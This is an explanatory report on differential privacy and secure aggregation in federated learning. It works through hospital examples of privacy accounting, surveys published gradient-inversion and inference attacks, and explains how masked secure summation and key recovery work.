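# Differentially private learning across several data holders with secure aggregation, and what is proved for convex and nonconvex losses

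## What does it mean to learn privately from data held by several parties?

In private distributed learning, several data holders train one statistical model on their combined records while limiting what anyone can infer about a single record. The data holders, or parties, may be hospitals, banks or mobile phone owners. Each party keeps its raw data and shares only the results of calculations on them, which is called federated learning. Two further tools protect the records. Secure multi-party computation, a branch of cryptography that began with talks by Andrew Yao in the 1980s, lets the parties compute a joint result without seeing one another's inputs. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, adds random noise to a result so that it depends very little on any one record.

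Google and Apple already run systems of this kind, according to *SoK*, a survey of methods that combine the two tools (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026). Google trains next-word prediction for its phone keyboard on masked and noisy contributions from users' devices, and Apple uses a similar method to learn which scenes iPhone owners like to photograph.

### A hundred hospitals and one classifier

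Suppose that 100 hospitals hold 500 patient records each and want one classifier, for instance a program that estimates whether a patient will be back within a month of discharge. (In 2018 Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, in *Distributed Learning without Distress*, motivated their methods with hospitals in this position.) In symbols, m = 100 parties hold n = 500 records each, which makes N = mn = 50,000 records in total. The classifier has d adjustable numbers, its parameters, and the vector θ collects them. For a single record z, the loss ℓ(θ; z) measures how far the classifier's prediction lies from the known outcome. Training is a search for a θ that makes the average loss small:

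F(θ) = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(θ; z), with the sum running over all N records.

Statisticians call F the empirical risk because it averages the loss over the records at hand. The population risk is the expected loss on new patients from the same population, and theorems treat it separately.

The usual search method is gradient descent. The gradient ∇F(θ) is a vector of d slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the average loss rises fastest. The method starts from some θ₀ and moves a little way in the opposite direction, T times over:

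θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇F(θₜ).

The number η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent is a variant that uses less computation by estimating the gradient at each step from a random batch of records.

The hospitals can do this without pooling their records. Hospital j computes gⱼ(θ), the average gradient over its own 500 records, and the gradient of the joint loss is the average of the hospitals' gradients, (g₁ + … + g₁₀₀)/100. A server uses that average to update θ, then sends θ back for the next round. Apart from rounding, a single computer holding all 50,000 records would produce the same final classifier. If the hospitals differ in size, their gradients have to be weighted by record count to give the average over all records. Jayaraman and colleagues instead weight every hospital equally, which gives a record in the smallest hospital the most influence.

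### Hiding the inputs and limiting the output

A local gradient is computed from patients' records, and a recipient can sometimes reconstruct those records from it. Secure computation keeps the individual gradients hidden by having the hospitals run a protocol that reveals only their sum to the server. A protocol specialised to sums is called secure aggregation. Cryptographers distinguish between semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but try to infer whatever they can from what they see, and malicious parties, who may deviate from it.

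Running such a protocol is equivalent to giving all inputs to a trusted party that announces only the outcome, as Beimel, Nissim and Omri (2011) explain in *Distributed Private Data Analysis*. The protocol does not protect the outcome itself. Suppose the hospitals securely count their patients with a rare disease on Monday and get 212, then repeat the count on Tuesday, after a single admission, and get 213. Anyone who knows who was admitted now knows that person's diagnosis, even though the cryptography worked both times.

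According to Beimel and colleagues, secure computation settles how to compute a function without exposing the inputs, while differential privacy settles which functions are safe to compute. *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a post by the US standards institute NIST, calls these input privacy and output privacy and treats both as necessary parts of a complete system. Neither tool can replace the other. For example, adding noise to the published count does not hide the raw records from whoever adds the noise.

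The two protections also differ greatly in strength. A cryptographic transcript leaks with negligible probability, but differential privacy leaks a measurable amount in any useful setting. *Frequency Estimation in the Shuffle Model with Almost a Single Message* (2021) therefore concludes that a combined system protects data only as well as its differential privacy does. Of the two, only differential privacy reduces accuracy, because it adds noise. *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) therefore recommends secure aggregation as the practical baseline for hospital networks, with differential privacy added where the hospitals need a formal guarantee. This is understandable as engineering, but hospitals that use only the baseline have no bound on what the finished classifier reveals about their patients.

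### Differential privacy, noise and repeated use

Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

For a small ε, an observer who sees the output can hardly tell which of the two datasets was used. The two probabilities can differ by at most a factor of 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and about 22,000 at ε = 10. According to *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide by Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), analysts usually keep ε below 1 for simple statistics but accept values up to 10 in deep learning, where the worst-case guarantee is rather weak.

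The term δ allows for failures of the privacy guarantee. According to the guide, each record has probability δ of being fully exposed in the worst case, so δ should be far smaller than 1/N. With 50,000 records and δ = 10⁻⁶, the expected number of exposed patients in that case is 0.05. When cryptography provides part of the protection, δ also includes the probability that the cryptography fails. Capano and colleagues consider typical values of this probability, such as 2⁻¹²⁸, negligible.

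Published values of ε are comparable only if they are based on the same definition of neighbouring datasets. Some papers define neighbours as datasets that differ by adding or removing one record, and others as datasets that differ by replacing one. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so at the same ε, a guarantee for replacement is roughly twice as strong as one for addition or removal. The calculations below use replacement.

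The amount of noise needed depends on the sensitivity Δ of the quantity to be published, which is the largest distance that quantity can move when one record changes. The Gaussian mechanism adds independent normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each coordinate, and the ratio of Δ to σ determines the privacy protection.

Training publishes something at every step, so the losses of privacy accumulate, and the (ε, δ) definition is clumsy at keeping the account. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, introduced a more convenient currency, zero-concentrated differential privacy or zCDP. It starts from the privacy loss Z, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the observed output under D and its probability under D′. A procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for all neighbours and every α > 1,

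E[exp((α − 1)Z)] ≤ exp((α − 1)αρ).

Roughly speaking, the privacy loss then behaves no worse than a normal variable with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a quantity of sensitivity Δ gives ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). Two releases with parameters ρ₁ and ρ₂ have a combined parameter of ρ₁ + ρ₂, so T steps with parameter ρ₀ each have a total of Tρ₀. This remains true when each step depends on the results of earlier ones, as in gradient descent. Further processing of a published result does not increase ρ, provided that it does not use the data again.

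The way back to (ε, δ) follows from a bound on large privacy losses. Under ρ-zCDP the probability that Z exceeds ρ + λ is at most exp(−λ²/4ρ). Setting this equal to δ and solving for λ gives

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

Suppose the hospitals want to publish the average length of stay over all 50,000 records, counting any stay above 30 days as 30. Replacing one record can move the average by at most Δ = 30/50,000 = 0.0006 days. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the conversion formula gives ρ ≈ 0.0175, so the noise needs a standard deviation of σ = Δ/√(2ρ) ≈ 5.35Δ ≈ 0.0032 days, or less than five minutes. A single hospital publishing its own average with the same protection would need a hundred times as much noise, nearly eight hours, because replacing one of its 500 records can move its average a hundred times as far.

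If the hospitals publish 100 such averages and want ε = 1 for all of them together, each average can use only a hundredth of ρ. The noise in each then grows by a factor of √100 = 10, to about 46 minutes. Under the older basic rule, which adds up the ε's and the δ's, the noise would be nearly nine hours. Gradient descent may take hundreds of steps, so this reduction in noise determines whether the method is usable.

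Without a cap such as the 30-day limit, a single extreme record could move the average arbitrarily far, and no finite amount of noise would hide it. Gradients pose the same problem, and the standard remedy is clipping. If a record's gradient is longer than a threshold C, the hospital shrinks it to length C and keeps its direction. Replacing one record then moves the average gradient by at most 2C/N, whatever the loss function. Clipping distorts the gradients that exceed the threshold.

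Gradient perturbation adds noise to the gradient at every step. Output perturbation instead trains without noise and adds it once to the finished parameters. This requires knowing how far those parameters can move when one record changes, which Capano and colleagues consider infeasible to calculate for neural networks.

### Whose data does the guarantee cover?

Everything above protects a single record. User-level privacy protects everything that one person or party has contributed, so *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) defines neighbouring datasets by adding or removing all of one client's records. The two guarantees are easy to confuse because both are written with ε and δ. *The Local Model*, a page by the open-source privacy project OpenDP, gives the example of taxi data, where a guarantee for single trips hides whether a given trip took place but may still reveal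 roughly how many trips a passenger made.

By Bun and Steinke's rule for groups, a procedure that satisfies ρ-zCDP for one record satisfies k²ρ-zCDP for k records together. For a patient with three records in the example above, ρ is nine times as large and ε rises from 1 to about 3.1. For a hospital's 500 records, ρ grows by a factor of 250,000 and ε rises to about 4,900, which gives no useful protection. To hide a hospital's entire contribution at ε = 1, the participants would have to design the noise for that purpose from the start. The sensitivity of the average stay would then be 0.3 days and the noise 1.6 days, which is too much for most uses of the average.

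The right unit of privacy depends on who the parties are. A phone usually belongs to one person, so user-level privacy protects that person. A hospital holds data on many people, each of whom needs protection even though the hospital's participation is no secret. In *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server*, Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021) argue for record-level privacy in this case. This report also uses record-level privacy for its hospitals, but a patient with several records gets weaker protection than the stated ε implies.

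### Who adds the noise?

In central privacy, a trusted curator collects the raw data and adds noise once. In local privacy, each party adds enough noise to protect its own data before sharing anything. Distributed privacy is a middle ground in which each party adds only part of the noise, too little to protect its data alone, and secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the contributions, which contains the combined noise.

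For example, suppose the hospitals count the diabetics among their 50,000 patients with ε = 1 and, where the noise is Gaussian, δ = 10⁻⁶. One record changes the count by at most 1.

| Who adds the noise | Who sees raw records | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| A curator, once (central) | The patient's hospital and the curator | 5.4 patients |
| Each hospital, in full (local) | The patient's hospital | 54 patients |
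| Each patient, in full (local, strictest form) | Nobody | about 215 patients |
| Each hospital, one hundredth of the variance, inside a secure sum (distributed) | The patient's hospital | 5.4 patients |

The pattern arises because the variances of independent errors add, so the sum of 100 full doses of noise has a standard deviation √100, or 10, times that of one dose. In the strictest form, each patient answers truthfully with a probability of 73 per cent and otherwise gives the opposite answer, and the server corrects the total for the expected number of false answers. The error then grows with √N. *Distributed Differential Privacy via Shuffling* (Cheu, Smith and colleagues, 2018) reports that any local protocol for summing N people's bits has an error of order at least √N/ε, compared with 1/ε for a curator. Capano and colleagues mention a telemetry system at Google, built on local privacy,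 that missed a signal common to a million users despite collecting billions of reports.

Authors use the word "local" differently. Many reserve it for the case in which people do not trust even their own hospital. Lowy and Razaviyayn consider that case unrealistic, since patients want their doctors to have accurate test results, and they study the arrangement in which each hospital protects everything it sends. They call this inter-silo record-level differential privacy, where a silo is a party. Its advantage is that a patient's protection holds even if the server and all the other hospitals conspire.

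Distributed privacy can match a central curator's accuracy without needing a curator. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, proved that a complete protocol of this type, including the rounding that cryptography requires, matches the central error up to constant factors. Cheu and colleagues came close to the central error for counts with a simpler device, a shuffler, which passes on everyone's messages in random order to hide who sent each one. Each party must still trust the protocol and trust enough of the other parties to add their shares of the noise.

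### Bowls, double wells and two kinds of theorem

The quality of the resulting classifier depends on the shape of the loss, and the theorems assume some of the following properties. A loss is G-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most G per unit of movement in θ; for a differentiable loss, this means that no gradient is longer than G. It is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β per unit of movement. It is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and μ-strongly convex if it also curves upwards everywhere at least as much as the quadratic (μ/2)‖θ‖². Logistic regression has a convex loss, and a penalty on large parameters makes it strongly convex. Neural network losses are generally nonconvex.

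Functions of a single parameter illustrate the difference. The function θ² is a bowl with slope 2θ, which is zero only at the bottom, and a small slope means that the minimum is near: where the slope is 0.04, the height above the minimum is 0.0004. The function (θ² − 1)² is a double well, with two minima of height 0 at θ = −1 and θ = 1 and a hill of height 1 between them. Its slope, 4θ(θ² − 1), is zero at both minima and also at the top of the hill. At θ = 0.01 the slope again has a size of 0.04, but the height is 0.9998. Gradient descent that starts exactly at θ = 0 never moves. A search can also settle in a local minimum that is far from the best. For example, adding 0.3θ to the double well leaves the right minimum about 0.6 higher than the left one, and a search may still end there.

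Researchers judge a private model by its excess risk or by how close it is to a stationary point. The excess risk is the model's expected loss minus the lowest achievable loss, E[F(θ)] − min F. A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero. It may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle, which rises in some directions and falls in others. At an approximate stationary point, the gradient is shorter than some small number. For convex losses, every exact stationary point is a global minimum. For general nonconvex losses, Lowy, Ghafelebashi and Razaviyayn (2022) note in *Private Non-Convex Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* that no algorithm can guarantee a meaningful bound on excess risk in polynomial time, so researchers measure the length of the gradient instead.

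Privacy and utility guarantees are both theorems. A privacy guarantee bounds how much the outputs reveal, for every pair of neighbouring datasets. A utility guarantee bounds the model's excess risk or the norm of the loss gradient. Either is trivial to obtain without the other, since a procedure that outputs random parameters without using the data is perfectly private, and exact training without noise has the best utility but no privacy guarantee.

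The privacy guarantee and the excess-risk bound also rest on different assumptions. Jayaraman and colleagues assume a strongly convex objective throughout, but for gradient perturbation they use this assumption only to bound the excess risk. Their privacy proof needs a bound on the length of each record's gradient, which determines the sensitivity. It then applies the zCDP rules for Gaussian noise, for adding up the privacy loss over T steps, and for converting the total to (ε, δ). If clipping enforces the gradient bound, the same privacy proof covers a neural network, but the excess-risk proof does not.

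## What can data holders infer about one another's records?

If a hospital trains a classifier on its own patients and publishes it, outsiders have one finished model to study. In joint training, each hospital receives a new θ every round, so after 200 rounds it holds 200 intermediate models. The change from one model to the next is that round's average gradient multiplied by the step size. Each hospital also knows its own gradient, and several hospitals may pool what they know. Running all of the training inside a cryptographic protocol would hide the intermediate models, but Capano and colleagues found this about ten times slower than federated training.

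### Subtraction and division

Suppose two hospitals compute gradients g₁ and g₂, and a secure protocol reveals only their sum. The first hospital can subtract g₁ from the sum to get g₂. With 100 hospitals, one hospital acting alone can recover only the sum of the other 99 gradients, but 99 colluding hospitals can recover the last hospital's gradient. No protocol that reveals the exact sum can prevent this, because the colluders need only that sum and their own gradients.

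A gradient can in turn reveal a record. Logistic regression estimates the probability p that a patient will be readmitted from a weighted sum of the patient's features x plus a constant. Let y be 1 if the patient was readmitted and 0 otherwise. The gradient for the weights is then (p − y)x, a multiple of the patient's features, and the gradient for the constant is p − y.

Suppose a 70-year-old patient stayed for 5 days, had 2 earlier admissions and was later readmitted, and the current model gives p = 0.3. The gradient is (−49, −3.5, −1.4) for the weights and −0.7 for the constant. Dividing the first by the second gives (70, 5, 2), which is the patient's record. The minus sign of −0.7 also reveals the readmission, since p − y is negative only when y = 1.

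If a data holder averages the gradient over a batch of records, dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient yields a weighted mixture of the patients' features. A logistic regression with a few dozen features also has far too few gradient entries to determine 500 records in one round. Neural networks have many more entries, which makes them easier to attack in this respect.

### Rebuilding records from gradients

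In early reconstruction attacks, the attacker starts with a guess, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the guess until this gradient matches the observed one. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested this approach on modern image models. They helped the attacker by using one image per gradient and a known label, but assumed a server that follows the protocol. Of five modern architectures trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, only one yielded an image with recognisable structure. Two others yielded faint traces of colour, and the remaining two almost pure noise. Three object detectors also resisted the attack when the clients trained normally.

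The attack's success depended heavily on small design choices. It worked on one version of an 18-layer network but failed on another of the same size that ordered the layers within each block differently. Valadi and colleagues conclude that this kind of reconstruction is improbable for modern image classifiers and detectors. Their conclusion does not cover attackers who already have a good statistical model of the client's data, and they leave open whether it holds for other kinds of data.

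That last exception matters for hospitals. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model on tables of patient data to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that one participant might be able to reconstruct private information from the other's model weights, and the partners did not extend the project. The regulator has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that participants assess the risks properly.

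Another family of attacks generalises the division in the patient example. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, study networks in which every first-layer neuron receives every input but responds only to some records. If exactly one record in the batch activates a neuron, dividing that neuron's gradients recovers the record exactly. The attacker then subtracts the record's contribution from the other neurons' gradients. This usually leaves some of those neurons with only one remaining record, so the attacker can repeat the process.

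With this method, an attacker who only observed honest training recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128, along with their labels. In one test on tabular data, the attacker recovered a complete batch of 64. A server that altered the first layer recovered more than 90 per cent of batches of several hundred. *SPEAR++* (2025) had raised the feasible batch size tenfold over its predecessor, but according to Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi it reaches only about 65 records on a network of the same width. *ARES* (2026) also handles large batches without changing the network's architecture, but it needs a server that actively interferes.

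These results are consistent with those of Valadi and colleagues, who excluded such methods because they usually require a server that tampers with the model. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's method needs no tampering, but it does need a fully connected first layer and the gradient of a single batch. Neural networks for tables of patient data often start with such a layer, unlike the image models that resisted reconstruction, so the findings on images offer hospitals little reassurance.

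Secure aggregation helps here only by making the batch larger. If four hospitals each compute a gradient on 32 records with the same θ, the average of their gradients is the gradient of one batch of 128 records, which is still small enough for the passive attack.

The evidence on text is more limited. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists language models among the newer targets of these attacks. In *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured leakage from a much simpler model, a logistic regression whose inputs are numerical summaries of tweets. They recovered the summaries exactly but had less success turning them back into words. One tweet, "Where are all the banana slugs?", came back word for word, while another was barely recognisable. This experiment shows that text can leak through gradients, but it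 does not measure a recovery rate for large language models.

### Membership and hidden properties

An attacker can learn something sensitive without reconstructing a record. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a known record was in the training data. If all the patients in the data have the same disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. In property inference, the attacker tries to learn a feature of another party's data, often one unrelated to the model's purpose.

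*Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) reports the standard early experiments on both. Its membership test works on models for text or locations, which store a separate vector for each word or place. A batch of text changes only the vectors of the words in it, so the update reveals those words. A curious party can then check whether they include every word of a known text. In two-party training on reviews of health services, the test detected every review that was in the batch. With batches of 32 reviews, 92 per cent of its positive results were correct, but with batches of 512 only 62 per cent were, because a larger batch is more likely to contain all the words of a review that is not in it.

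To infer a property, the curious party computes gradients on batches of its own data with and without the property, trains a second classifier to tell these gradients apart, and then applies it to the other party's gradients. Melis and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that the attacker ranks a random batch with the property above a random batch without it; guessing gives 0.5. When two parties trained a model to recognise gender in photographs, the attacker could tell with an AUC of 1.0 whether a batch included Black people, although race and gender were practically uncorrelated in the data. The attacker could also tell when photographs of a particular person started and stopped appearing in the other party's data.

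The party can strengthen this attack without breaking the protocol by training its local copy of the model to recognise the property as well as do the main task, then sending in the resulting updates. Cryptographers still call such a party semi-honest, because a semi-honest party has to follow the protocol but can choose its own inputs.

The attack becomes weaker with more participants. On photographs, its AUC was around 0.8 with 12 participants and fell with larger numbers, though some people who wrote online reviews could still be identified with 30 participants. When the parties averaged whole models instead of single gradients, Melis and colleagues could detect two of the four faces they looked for. An attacker may also be unable to tell which party the information comes from, unless it first appears just after a new party joins.

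*Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko, 2020) studies an attacker with much less information. Two parties train a model under perfect secure computation, so neither sees any gradients, and afterwards each can only submit records to the finished model and read its predictions. One party, the attacker, wants to know whether an attribute is split 33:67 or 67:33 in the other party's data. It trains 100 imitation models on data with one split or the other, sends them and the real model the same set of up to 1,000 queries, and compares the responses.

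On real data the attacker was right in 61 to 98 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Leaving the sensitive attribute out of training lowered this only to between 59 and 96 per cent, because other attributes are correlated with it. For example, the attacker could infer the split of incomes in census data almost perfectly even when the model was trained without income data. On hospital records, accuracy was about 60 per cent for patients' gender and 71 to 75 per cent for the number of their insurance claims.

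The set-up favours the attacker, which has several thousand additional records from a similar population and has to choose between only two widely separated splits. When there were five possible splits for gender in the census data, the attacker was right in 44 to 59 per cent of cases, against 20 per cent by chance. Still, two-party training by hospitals or banks would look much like this set-up.

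### Do other parties' updates provide enough noise?

*Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a secure sum over many parties could protect each of them without added noise, by hiding each update among dozens of others. In the experiment, the server sees the exact sum of updates from 60 to 90 clients in the first round of training and has to decide which of two candidate updates one client submitted. The server treats the sum of the other updates as Gaussian noise and estimates its mean and spread by simulating the training.

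For a small model with 210 parameters, trained on census data, the server could keep both its false positive and false negative rates as low as 0.5 per cent. Even with ε = 7, differential privacy would require a δ of more than 0.1, which makes the guarantee useless. Increasing the number of clients from 60 to 90 made little difference. Privacy was even weaker for a larger model with 7,850 parameters, trained on handwritten digits.

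The number of parameters explains the failure. Let s be the distance between the two candidate updates, measured in standard deviations of the noise that the other clients happen to supply. In the notation used here, Ngo and colleagues show that for the worst pair of updates of bounded length

s ≥ 2√(d/(m − 1)).

Each additional parameter gives the server more information, which the m − 1 other clients only partly hide. The noise in the earlier hospital examples, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, corresponds to s ≈ 0.19. Reaching that level without added noise would take about 24,000 other clients, even for the model with 210 parameters.

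This experiment is a worst case. The server already knows the two candidates, which Ngo and colleagues chose because they are especially easy to distinguish, and the attack targets a client's whole update, not a single patient. A typical update may be much harder to identify, but a privacy guarantee has to hold for every pair. The experiment also assumed that the clients' data were independent and that the server saw only one round, both of which made the server's task harder.

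Further rounds give an observer more sums to compare. If all 100 hospitals contribute to one round and 99 to the next, and the gradients change little between rounds, the difference between the sums is roughly the absent hospital's gradient. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) develops this idea to infer properties of individual clients from sums over changing groups.

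Fixed participation removes that clue. In *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022), pharmaceutical companies train a model together under secure aggregation. If all of them take part in every round, a company can still find out that one of the others used a particular training sample, but not which one. The project considers the remaining risk acceptable in combination with legal controls. This may be reasonable for a few companies bound by contract, but it rests on a judgement about their behaviour, not a mathematical bound.

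A malicious server can obtain information about one user's data from the sum more directly, by sending different models to different users. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that this works however many users take part. It works even if the summation protocol is perfectly secure, because the server manipulates what the users compute before the protocol begins.

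### Unmixing sums in a decentralised network

In some systems with no central server, each party exchanges updates only with its neighbours in a network and uses secure aggregation to learn a weighted average of their models. Colluding parties at different places in the network see different mixtures of the same updates, which they can combine to recover individual updates. For example, if a and b are two other parties' updates, and one colluder learns a + b while another learns a + 2b, subtracting the first sum from the second gives b, and subtracting b from the first gives a.

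In practice the colluders may not know the weights. Yu and colleagues showed that finding the weights and the updates together is a version of the hidden subset sum problem, long studied in cryptography. They attacked it with lattice reduction, which finds short vectors in a grid of points. In random networks of 10 parties with 20 links, where 60 per cent of the parties colluded, the true weights were among the candidates in 98 of 100 trials, but there were about 1,500 candidates on average, and the attackers needed knowledge of the network to narrow them down. When 80 per cent colluded, the true weights were always among the candidates, which numbered only 18. With 20 parties and 70 per cent colluding, the attack succeeded in 72 per cent of trials.

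The lattice attack works only if the part of the network under attack has at least as many colluders as honest parties. It recovers exact updates only in the first round, when everyone starts from the same known model; in later rounds it recovers the parties' models but not their updates. A colluder with only one honest neighbour can find that neighbour's model by subtraction, without using lattices. If every party is connected to every other with equal weights, all the colluders see the same sum and learn nothing more by sharing what they see. The 100 hospitals with a single global sum are in this position, so the lattice attack does not threaten them.

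Yu and colleagues also tested two ways of adding noise. When each party added noise to its own update before aggregation, the mixtures had the same structure as before, so the attackers could still separate the updates, though the updates they recovered were noisy. This does not break local differential privacy, whose guarantee covers anything computed from a noisy update, but secure aggregation added little to the protection.

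Noise on the aggregate, by contrast, disrupted the equations, and the original attack recovered none of the true weight vectors. An error-tolerant version found 25 to 50 per cent of them, too few to complete the attack. Yu and colleagues call this result preliminary, and a better attack may recover more.

The result for local noise implies that when data holders each add a share of the noise, their privacy depends on an aggregation that an attacker cannot undo. If 100 hospitals each add a hundredth of the intended variance and an attacker separates their updates, each update carries only a tenth of the intended standard deviation.

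### What a record-level guarantee limits

The definition of differential privacy directly limits membership inference. Let S be the set of outputs that lead an attacker to declare that a certain record was in the data. The probability of S when the record is there is the attacker's detection rate, and its probability when another record has taken its place is the false-alarm rate. The definition therefore says that

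detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ.

At ε = 1, an attacker who accepts false alarms in 1 per cent of cases can detect at most 2.7 per cent of the records that are present, regardless of method or prior knowledge. At ε = 10, the bound is far above 100 per cent, so it sets no limit at this false-alarm rate. The guarantee also restricts reconstruction, because someone who could reliably rebuild a patient's record from the output could also tell that the patient was there. *SPEAR++* reports that its reconstruction attack is robust to differential privacy noise. This is compatible with the guarantee, because a small amount of noise gives a large ε and therefore a weak bound.

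The bound applies to all the sums and models the participants see, provided the privacy accounting includes every round. It still holds if a curious hospital subtracts its own gradient, because this is further processing of a noisy result, as long as the hospital doesn't know the noise.

Record-level privacy can still reveal facts about a party's whole dataset. Suppose that two hospitals with 500 patients each want to publish their combined number of diabetic patients with record-level privacy at ε = 1, which again takes noise with a standard deviation of 5.4 patients. The first hospital can subtract its own count and learn the share of diabetics in the second hospital to within about one percentage point. This doesn't violate any patient's privacy guarantee, because replacing one patient would hardly change that share, but it does reveal the second hospital's patient mix, which that hospital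 may regard as confidential.

Differential privacy is designed to hide individuals while letting useful algorithms learn facts about populations, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Melis and colleagues likewise note that record-level privacy limits membership inference but does not prevent the inferences they draw about properties of groups of records.

With 100 hospitals, a curious hospital learns the overall share of diabetics among patients at the other 99, which protects each of those hospitals to some extent. This protection comes from combining many hospitals' data, and the record-level guarantee adds almost nothing to it. It is lost if most of the other hospitals collude with the curious one.

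### The price of hiding a whole party

Party-level privacy, which is user-level privacy applied to a whole hospital, would protect the hospital's patient mix. Melis and colleagues say it would in theory limit all the attacks in their paper. But the noise added to the count of diabetics has to be 500 times as large as under record-level privacy.

Whether this is tolerable depends on the number of parties. The table gives the standard deviation of the noise in the overall share of diabetics when each hospital has 500 patients, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

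| Number of hospitals | Record-level privacy | Party-level privacy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 percentage points | 270 percentage points |
| 30 | 0.04 | 18 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

With two hospitals, party-level privacy requires so much noise that the result is meaningless, because a hospital that learned the joint share could work out the other's share. With 10,000 parties the noise is negligible, so the approach suits phones much better than hospitals.

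Training a model is harder than publishing one number because every parameter needs noise in every round. In 2018, Melis and colleagues tried to train a gender classifier with party-level privacy, using an algorithm that others had developed for thousands of users. The model never converged with up to 30 participants, and they expected reasonable accuracy only with at least thousands. This was a single task, and better algorithms may have lowered the threshold since, but they cannot remove the underlying problem. Each of 30 parties makes up a thirtieth of the data, so a model that hardly depends on any one party must discard much of what it could learn from them. A small group of hospitals that wants an accurate model therefore has to protect facts about whole institutions mainly by contract.

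## How are gradients summed in secret, and how much noise does that save?

In every round of training, the 100 hospitals must add up their gradients without showing them to the server or to one another. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) describe the now-standard protocol for this in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. They designed it at Google for mobile phones, which can disconnect at any moment, but hospitals can use it too.

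### Turning gradients into whole numbers

The protocol works with whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed modulus R, as hours do on a clock. Gradient entries are decimal fractions, so each hospital first multiplies them by a fixed scale and rounds the results. Negative numbers use the upper part of the range, so with R = 100, −5 becomes 95. R has to be large enough for the sum of all the hospitals' entries, because a sum that doesn't fit wraps around to a wrong value, and the error can't be detected from the result.

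Suppose every gradient entry lies between −1 and 1 and the hospitals round it to one of 65,536 levels, which takes 16 bits. The sum of 100 such entries needs a modulus of about 6.6 million, or 23 bits. Rounding changes an entry by at most 0.000015, about 200 times less than the privacy noise calculated below. Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026) also found in *DISAGG* that rounding hardly affects the model when the modulus is at least 2³².

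### A secret sum of three numbers

Three hospitals hold the gradient entries 0.12, −0.05 and 0.08. They multiply these by a scale of 100 and reduce the results modulo 100, which gives 12, 95 and 8. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number between 0 and 99, called a mask: 37 for hospitals 1 and 2, 81 for hospitals 1 and 3, and 64 for hospitals 2 and 3. The lower-numbered hospital in each pair adds the mask to its scaled entry, and the other subtracts it.

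| Hospital | Encoded entry | Masks | Message to the server (modulo 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | + 37 + 81 | 30 |
| 2 | 95 | − 37 + 64 | 22 |
| 3 | 8 | − 81 − 64 | 63 |

The server adds the messages and gets 115, which is 15 modulo 100. Dividing by the scale gives 0.15, the correct sum. The masks cancel because each is added once and subtracted once.

The messages reveal nothing except this total. Hospital 1's message of 30 could have come from any entry from 0 to 99, since its masks could have had any value. The wrap-around is essential because if the hospitals added the masks as ordinary numbers, a very large message would suggest a large entry.

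A gradient with a million entries needs a million masks for every pair of hospitals. Instead of exchanging them all, each pair agrees on a short random seed, which both hospitals expand into the same list of masks with a pseudorandom generator. They get the seed through a Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Each hospital publishes one key and keeps another private, and each member of a pair combines its own private key with the other's public key to compute the same seed. The server passes on the public keys but cannot feasibly compute the seed from them.

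### When a hospital drops out

Suppose hospital 3 loses its connection before sending its message. The server has 30 + 22 = 52, but the correct sum of the remaining entries is 12 + 95 = 107, or 7 modulo 100. The difference of 45 comes from hospital 3's two masks, 81 and 64, which no longer cancel. The server needs hospital 3's private key to remove them.

The hospitals prepare for this at the start by splitting their private keys with Shamir's secret sharing. To let any two of three hospitals recover a key, its owner draws a random straight line whose height at x = 0 is the key. For a key of 42, the line might be 42 + 17x, calculated modulo the prime number 101. The three hospitals receive its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 59, 76 and 93. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the key, while a single point is consistent with every possible key. To require a larger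 number t of hospitals, the owner uses a polynomial of degree t − 1 instead.

Hospitals 1 and 2 can therefore send the server their shares of hospital 3's key, and the server recomputes the two masks. *LightSecAgg* (2021) works through a similar case in which one of three users drops out and two shares are enough to recover a key.

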